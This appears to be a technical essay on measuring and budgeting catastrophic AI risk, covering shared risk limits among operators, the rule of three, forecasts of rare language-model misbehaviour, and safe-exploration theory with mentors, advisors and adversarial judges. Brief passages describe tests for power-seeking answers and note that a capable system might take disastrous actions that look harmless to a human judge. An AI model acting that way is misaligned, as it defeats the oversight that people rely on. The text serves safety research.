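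In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies use numerical limits on risk to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous without further safeguards. Companies would then rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The Mars programme supports their caution about estimates. But a capability threshold doesn't become stricter when a company runs ten times as many copies of a model, so someone would have to revisit the underlying limit on risk whenever exposure grew.

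### Who would hold a shared budget

If five operators each have a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every year and their failures are independent, the total is 4.9% in the first year and

$$1-0.99^{5\times10}\approx39.5\%$$

over ten years. Every operator could truthfully report that it had met its limit. To keep the ten-year total at 1%, each would have to accept a limit of about 0.02% a year. If five more operators entered the market, all with the original allowance of 1% a year, the ten-year risk would rise to 63%. Under a fixed total, newcomers could get a share only from the existing operators or from a reserve.

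Aviation has no such shared limit. The FAA says it aims for no catastrophic failure condition to occur on any airliner the standard covers, but it judges each type of aircraft separately because manufacturers apply for approval one type at a time. A manufacturer's limit does not become stricter when a rival introduces a new aircraft. This is tolerable when a crash of one manufacturer's aircraft does not destroy the others' fleets.

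COSPAR tried to divide a total among rival states, but it had no power to enforce the shares and still has none. According to IDA, a US research institute, following COSPAR's policy is an accepted way to meet a state's duties under the Outer Space Treaty, but international law does not require it. *Planetary Contamination II*, a study of Soviet and American practice, warned that strict standards could make a country's programme much more expensive without significantly reducing the probability of contamination. It compared the problem to fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests, where each country's policy also has to take account of what others do. It proposed that, before recommending a policy, COSPAR estimate how many microbes had already reached Mars and Venus and how many more would arrive on Soviet missions alone.

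The warning applies when the other side's risk is already very high. If Soviet missions had a 90% chance of contaminating Mars, cutting the American risk from 1% to 0.1% would have lowered the total by only 0.09 percentage points. If the Soviet risk had been negligible, the same cut would have lowered it by 0.9 points. In the example with five AI operators, one that stopped altogether would reduce the ten-year risk from 39.5% to 33.1%. That reduction of 6.4 points is more than six times the whole 1% budget, so the operator's own contribution is significant. But the other four would still keep the total risk far over the limit, and the operator that stopped would give up all its revenue while everyone shared the benefit.

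Choosing who holds the budget would therefore be contentious. A company can hold its own budget. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but neither has authority over another company. A national regulator could refuse a licence to a domestic company but not to a foreign one. An international body could cover everyone, but only if states gave it powers that COSPAR never had, including access to records of use that companies and governments often keep secret.

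The operators would also disagree about how to divide the total. Shares in proportion to present use would reward whoever expanded fastest before the rules took effect. Equal shares would give a small laboratory as much as a company with a hundred times its customers, and an auction would favour the richest. Operators may also come to see any fixed share as an entitlement, so one that could reduce its risk at little expense would have no reason to go below its limit. A budget holder could address this by also requiring every reasonable precaution, as the FAA does when it requires safe design regardless of the calculated probability. Without a budget holder, though, nobody would enforce the shares, and the total would not limit the risk.

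### A worked allocation

Suppose five operators and a regulator agree to limit the total probability of a catastrophe that would end all later episodes everywhere to 1% over ten years. The regulator reserves 0.2% for causes nobody has listed and for new operators. It divides the remaining 0.8% equally, so each operator gets 0.16%.

Each operator then has to forecast its exposure. One operator expects to run 30,000 agents throughout the ten years, or 2.63 billion agent-hours, and to release one new model a year. It divides its share of the limit equally between flaws common to all copies of a model and failures that arise separately during use.

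| Part of the budget | Probability over ten years | Exposure | Limit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 0.2% | none assigned | none |
| Four other operators | 0.64% | their own forecasts | set by each |
| Flaws shared by all copies of a model | 0.08% | 10 releases | 0.008% per release |
| Failures arising separately in use | 0.08% | 2.63 billion agent-hours | $3.0\times10^{-13}$ per hour |

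The limit per release caps the probability that the model contains a flaw that ever causes the catastrophe in any copy. A limit per hour suits this risk poorly, because extra hours add little to the danger from a flaw that all copies share. The parts of the limit add up to an upper bound on the total risk, because Boole's inequality holds even when failures depend on one another. If two operators build on the same flawed software, the sum counts that flaw twice, which makes the plan stricter than necessary.

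Forecasts of exposure go out of date. Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan, in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, observed that the original standard for Mars had assumed as many as 60 missions, and that each completed exploration could change both the strategy and the standard. If ten missions had each used one-sixtieth of the total limit and scientists then decided that 20 more would be enough, each of those 20 could have had two and a half times the original share. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has called for continued assessment of safety-critical systems throughout an aircraft's life, using its operating record.

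For AI, a recount is more likely to tighten the limits. Suppose that after two years without a failure, the operator wants to run 300,000 agents instead of 30,000. Those two years still used up a fifth of the budget for failures in use, leaving 0.064%. The next eight years would now include about 21 billion agent-hours, so the permitted hazard falls from $3.0\times10^{-13}$ to $3.0\times10^{-14}$ per hour. More frequent releases also lower the limit on shared flaws for each release. The original plan has eight releases left, each with a limit of 0.008%. If the operator moves to four releases a year, there will be 32, and the limit for each falls to 0.002%.

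The operator should do this recount before it adds the agents, and it should not use the reserve to cover growth it chose. If it can't justify the lower hazard, it can run fewer agents, persuade another operator to give up part of its share, or stop when the budget runs out. With 300,000 agents at the old hazard, the budget would run out in less than ten months.

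## Estimating and learning about a failure that has never happened

An operator that accepts the worked allocation's limit of $3.0\times10^{-13}$ per agent-hour also has to show that its agents meet it. The operator has no past cases to count for a failure that would end everything, but it has a record of safe episodes, and it can test for milder failures or calculate the risk from theory.

### What a clean record shows

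Suppose that a system has completed $n$ independent episodes without failing, and that its hazard $p$ was the same in all of them. The probability of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually reject any hazard that would make the record less than 5% likely, which leaves hazards up to

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the hazard is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. After 1,000 safe episodes, the bound is 0.3%. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million safe episodes. Supporting a claim of one in a billion per flight hour takes three billion safe hours, ten times the lifetime total of the airliner fleet in the earlier example. To support the limit per agent-hour, 30,000 agents would have to run without failure for about 38,000 years.

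The bound means that a system with a hazard above $3/n$ would have less than a 5% chance of completing $n$ episodes without a failure. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the hazard is below $3/n$. The bound also gives little assurance about the future, because a system with a hazard of exactly $3/n$ has a 95% chance of failing within the next $n$ episodes.

Collecting the evidence can be as dangerous as deployment. If the true hazard is one in a million per episode, a test of three million episodes has a 95% chance of ending in failure. If the hazard is one in ten million, the chance is still 26%. To keep the chance below 1%, the hazard would have to be about one in 300 million, which is 300 times lower than the one-in-a-million limit the test is meant to establish.

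An operator who wants a probability for future failures also needs a prior, an opinion about the hazard before the first episode. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability that the next $m$ episodes are safe, given $n$ safe ones, is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After $n$ safe episodes, the chance of a failure in the next $m$ is about one half if $m=n$, however large $n$ is. A system that has survived a billion episodes has about an even chance of failing before it completes another billion. To bring the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 episodes down to 1%, the operator needs about 990,000 safe episodes first.

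The figure of one half depends on the prior. The uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the hazard is above 50%, which is a strange assumption for a machine designed to be safe. The Jeffreys prior, also standard, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and lowers the chance of a failure in the next $n$ episodes to about 29%. If the prior is the earlier shared-flaw example, where a model has a 90% chance of being harmless, then after 1,000 safe episodes the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is only 2.5%. The record is the same in each case, but it contains almost no information about hazards far below $1/n$, so the prior determines how much weight they get.

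All these figures assume that future episodes resemble past ones, so the reference-class problem returns whenever a model gains tool access or a new version replaces it. Episodes in which copies do the same routine task at the same moment also provide less evidence than the same number of independent episodes.

### Records that only survivors keep

A failure can be recorded only if someone survives it. If the delivery robot is destroyed, its operator can record the loss. But if a catastrophe would leave nobody to keep records, no record that anyone can consult will include one, however likely it was.

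A clean record is evidence of safety, even though survivors could not have observed any other. Suppose 1,000 worlds each adopt a new technology. In half of them it is harmless, and in the other half it has a 1% chance per year of ending everything. After 100 years, all 500 harmless worlds remain, along with about 183 of the dangerous ones, so 73% of the surviving worlds have the harmless technology. People who started with even odds and survived the century are therefore right to become more confident that their technology is harmless.

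It is a mistake to estimate the hazard by counting failures among survivors. In the example, 317 worlds have ended, but the survivors' combined records contain no catastrophes. The operator of many robots can correct this error by dividing total losses by total trips, but nobody can do that here because nobody sees the lost worlds.

A record of zero failures also doesn't show how close the system came to failing in each episode. A test that measures this can provide more information from the same number of episodes.

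### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a deployed model may receive billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test how often a model will misbehave in a much larger deployment.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and harmful instructions once. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a given behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the model. A query can therefore have a measurable risk even if it produced no harmful answer in the test.

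Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of its rarity, $\ln n$.
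3. Extend the line to the size of the deployment, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast applies that factor again.

| One query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
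|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The straight line is an assumption with some theoretical support. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel, has a tail that forms a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel form partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, then checked it against data.

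The forecast also gives the aggregate risk, which is the probability that at least one of $n$ queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. This risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous, just as small hazards accumulate over many episodes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered harmful information about 19 chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with what happened over 10,000 or more. They also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to the model. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries instead of a line to the ten highest.

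| Quantity forecast | Average error, straight-line method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set level, harmful information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful information, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 is a factor of about 50. The straight-line method came within a factor of ten of the highest elicitation probability in 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, and in 72% of forecasts across all settings. Since the average error was 1.7, the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. In many of those misses, the predicted and actual probabilities were both tiny, and the average error in the probability itself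 was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted how many contained the key information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Such predictions are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but an operator could not use them to certify a limit of one in a million.

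The forecasts also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones. Attackers who adapt to the model break that assumption, as do users who find new uses for the model. The largest deployment the researchers studied was about 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the forecast errors tended to grow with the size of the deployment.

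The method depends on repetition. A researcher can ask a model the same question 500 times in a laboratory, and a harmful answer there hurts nobody. A catastrophe needs further steps after the answer: someone or something acts on it, safeguards fail, and the damage proves irreversible. Its probability is

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{behaviour})\times\mathbb{P}(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{behaviour}),$$

and the forecast covers only the first factor. The second resembles the probability that a microbe would grow on Mars, on which estimates once differed by ten orders of magnitude. The researchers also have to know which behaviour to look for. And when agents send each other messages, as in the July 2026 incident, one agent's answer changes the next agent's query, so the queries are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution.

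### When the calculation itself is wrong

An operator without enough data can still calculate a risk from engineering or physics, and the answer may be extremely small. In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* that such a figure mostly reflects the reliability of the argument behind it. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

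$$\mathbb{P}(X)=\mathbb{P}(X\mid A)\,\mathbb{P}(A)+\mathbb{P}(X\mid\text{not }A)\,\mathbb{P}(\text{not }A).$$

A safety report gives only $\mathbb{P}(X\mid A)$, the probability of the catastrophe $X$ if the report's argument is sound ($A$). Suppose that this probability is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is unsound. The possibility of an unsound argument then adds one in a million to the total probability of catastrophe, which is a thousand times the reported figure. A refined calculation that lowers the reported figure to one in a trillion leaves the total almost unchanged.

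An argument can fail through a mistake in arithmetic, a model that leaves something out, or a wrong theory. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of around 6 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions of lithium-7. They understood nuclear physics well enough, and rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

The argument's weak point is that nobody can calculate $\mathbb{P}(X\mid\text{not }A)$. If a proof of safety is flawed, the assessor is left with whatever they would have believed without it. A physicist's mistake in calculating the risk that a new kettle will destroy the planet is no reason to worry about the kettle. The argument matters when there was a serious reason for concern before the calculation, as critics believed there was for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that Ord and his co-authors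 used as their main example.

The operator in the worked allocation had a limit of 0.08% over ten years for failures in use. If its safety analysis has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 10%, the error term alone contributes 0.1%, which is more than the whole limit.

A second, independent argument helps more than refining the first. Suppose each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and the risk of failure is one in a thousand when every argument is unsound. With one argument, the error term is one in a million. Adding a second argument with independent flaws reduces it to one in a billion, because the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. But if half of the flaws affect both arguments, for instance because both rely on the same data, the term falls only by about half.

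### Regret and mistakes that cannot be repaired

A system that learns while it operates may also have to take a risk to find out how large the risk is. Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, which is the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collected. The goal is typically for regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. A learner with a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million is doing well by this standard. The standard suits failures the learner can recover from, such as late deliveries, but not failures that destroy it.

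*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows with a small example why no learner can guarantee low regret in general. A learner has two actions. In one possible world, the first action pays one point every round, while the second leads to a trap, a state that pays nothing forever. In the other, the roles are reversed. A learner that does not know which world it is in can find out only by taking an action that may lead to the trap. If it starts with the first action with probability $q$, its expected loss over $T$ rounds is about $(1-q)T$ in one world and $qT$ in the other, so in at least one of them it loses at least half of the available points on average.

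Most guarantees rely on assumptions that avoid this problem. Some researchers assume that there are no traps. Others divide the learning into episodes and return the learner to the start after each one, as a simulator does. Some measures of regret also don't count earlier mistakes, because they compare the learner with the best policy from its current position. A learner in a trap has no further regret, since no policy could do better from there.

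### Curiosity without a limit

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses the same forgiving standard. It calls an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. The paper proves that, for any event, such an agent will with probability one either cause the event or reach a point after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of self-destruction without losing most of its other abilities.

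The reason is that the agent has to keep trying everything. It can never rule out that some sequence of actions it has not tried lately would now yield far more reward than its present policy. The theorem assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. If one did, the agent could recognise that it had nothing left to gain and stop exploring.

The result concerns what happens eventually, and that may take a very long time. Suppose that an agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ and that 1% of its explorations are fatal. The hazards, $0.01/t$, sum to infinity, so the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually. But it still has an 87% chance of surviving a million steps, and its chance of survival stays above one half for more than $10^{29}$ steps. The theorem shows that a designer cannot have both unlimited exploration and lasting safety. It does not establish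 when the agent will be destroyed, and an agent can avoid this fate by giving up some possible rewards.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and relies on the mentor's knowledge instead of running experiments that might destroy it. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers tends to zero.

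### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build survival into the objective. In each round $t$ the learner observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The learner tries to maximise the product

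$$\mu_1\mu_2\cdots\mu_T,$$

which is the survival formula with $\mu_t=1-p_t$. Regret is the mentor's probability of surviving all $T$ rounds minus the learner's. It must tend to zero as a total, because a small average risk per round can still add up to near-certain catastrophe. The learner never observes the payoffs, since nobody can see a probability of catastrophe in the world, only whether a catastrophe has occurred.

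Their first result is that if the learner asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds, there are cases in which the mentor is certain to survive but the learner's probability of survival tends to zero. In one such case, the possible situations are divided into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk. Knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the others.

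Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the learner may ask 1,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections remain unknown, and the learner guesses wrong half the time in those sections. It can find out which guesses are wrong only by asking. In the paper's construction, a wrong guess has an average risk of at most 0.0025%. At that maximum, about 450,000 wrong guesses leave the learner with a survival probability of roughly one in 77,000.

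Asking can become rare if the problem has more structure:

- The mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations. The paper calls this local generalisation. The learner must also be able to measure how similar two situations are.
- The mentor must follow a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. It is 1 for rules such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance". With this measure, situations must also arise with enough randomness that no small set of them becomes too probable. If an adversary can choose every situation, the class has to meet a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, which even the braking rules do not meet.

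Under these conditions, the learner can follow a standard learning algorithm in familiar situations and ask the mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. The algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking for help keeps each mistake close to something the mentor has already shown to be safe. As the number of planned rounds grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help tend to zero.

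The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 1% chance of failing in each round, the mentor and the agent are both almost certain to fail within 1,000 rounds, even if the agent's regret is near zero. Plaut and colleagues suggest perhaps avoiding a high-stakes application altogether if no mentor is almost always safe.

### Irreversible worlds without resets

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which some states cannot be left, the number of states may be infinite and nobody resets the learner. Regret here compares the learner's reward with the mentor's when both start in the same state and then act independently. If the mentor reaches a good closed class and the learner falls into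 a bad one, the mistake reduces the learner's reward in every later round.

The main step links survival to reward. Let $R$ be a bound on the learner's total regret in the survival problem. The paper proves that the same learner loses at most $(T+1)R$ in reward over $T$ rounds, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and generalise between similar states. With $R=1\%$ and 1,000 rounds, that is about 10 points out of a possible 1,000. The average loss per round therefore tends to zero whenever $R$ does. As before, the share of rounds in which the learner asks also tends to zero.

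The bound on the share of rounds with a question can approach zero extremely slowly. If each state is described by $n$ numbers, it shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table leaves out the constants, which depend on the problem.

| Numbers describing a state | One million rounds | One trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

The bound on lost reward per round shrinks about as slowly. These are worst-case bounds, and a learner might do much better in practice, but a robot with a camera needs far more than 100 numbers to describe what it sees. The algorithm is not ready for practical use, according to the 2025 paper. It also needs a perfect test of whether a state is unfamiliar, and building one remains a major open problem. A learner that mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one will act without asking, which is dangerous.

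### An advisor who never falls into a trap

Kosoy had already obtained a guarantee for worlds with traps, under different assumptions. Her learner can delegate any action to an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take the same action. Otherwise it delegates and learns from what the advisor does.

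This learner can outperform its advisor. An advisor who takes the best action one time in a hundred is good enough if their other actions are harmless, because the learner can work out which of the harmless actions yields the highest reward. In the mentor model of Plaut and his co-authors, the learner is only guaranteed to come close to the mentor's performance.

Kosoy's bounds grow with the learner's effective planning horizon of $M$ steps, in proportion to $M^{3/4}$ for regret and $M^{1/4}$ for the number of delegations. With a horizon of 100 million steps, these factors are one million and 100. The worst-case bounds also grow with the number of hypotheses $N$, at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$. Even 100 hypotheses multiply both bounds by at least 1,000, which puts the regret bound above the total reward available. The guarantee also leaves some chance of a trap, because the learner discards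 hypotheses that have become improbable and may discard the true one.

No physical design can reduce that chance to exactly zero. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* gives the example of cosmic rays, which can flip bits in a computer's memory and have some tiny probability of producing whatever sequence of false observations would convince a well-designed system to do harm. A comment on the post describes a version of Kosoy's method that also relaxes the condition on the advisor, allowing it a small probability of losing long-term value. This change matters if people want the learner to prevent a catastrophe that the advisor cannot prevent alone, because an advisor facing such a danger is already exposed to a trap and so fails the original condition.

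### Failures on paper

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a model of learning in which each episode leaves a transcript of what the system observed and did. During training, a judge can look at any transcript, including an invented one, and say whether the system made a catastrophic decision. The judge is not available during a real episode, and a single real catastrophe counts as complete failure. Because the judge can assess invented transcripts, training can begin with imagined catastrophes before the system has any contact with the world.

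| Proposal | Who knows what is dangerous | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | A mentor who takes over exploration | The learner's possible models of the world include the true one. |
| Kosoy | An advisor who can act for the learner | The advisor never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally. |
| Plaut and colleagues | A mentor who demonstrates actions | Safe actions remain nearly safe in similar situations. |
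| Christiano | A judge of real and invented transcripts | Some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the world does. |

With unlimited computing power, the designer could run the system in every possible environment before each real episode, and retrain it whenever the judge found a catastrophic transcript. Since nobody can do this, Christiano suggests using an adversary, a second system that learns to invent situations in which the first one fails. The two play a fixed number of games before each real episode. If the adversary wins any of them, the first system trains on that failure and the games start again.

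Failures in these games do no real harm, so the games can be run enough times for the rule of three to give a useful bound. If the adversary loses 3,000 independent games in a row against a fixed system, the 95% upper bound on its chance of winning the next is 0.1%. This bound carries over to the world only if the adversary is at least as likely to find a fatal situation as the world is to produce one. The judge can also fail, because a powerful system might take a disastrous action that looks harmless to a person. Christiano therefore wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more capable than the system in training.
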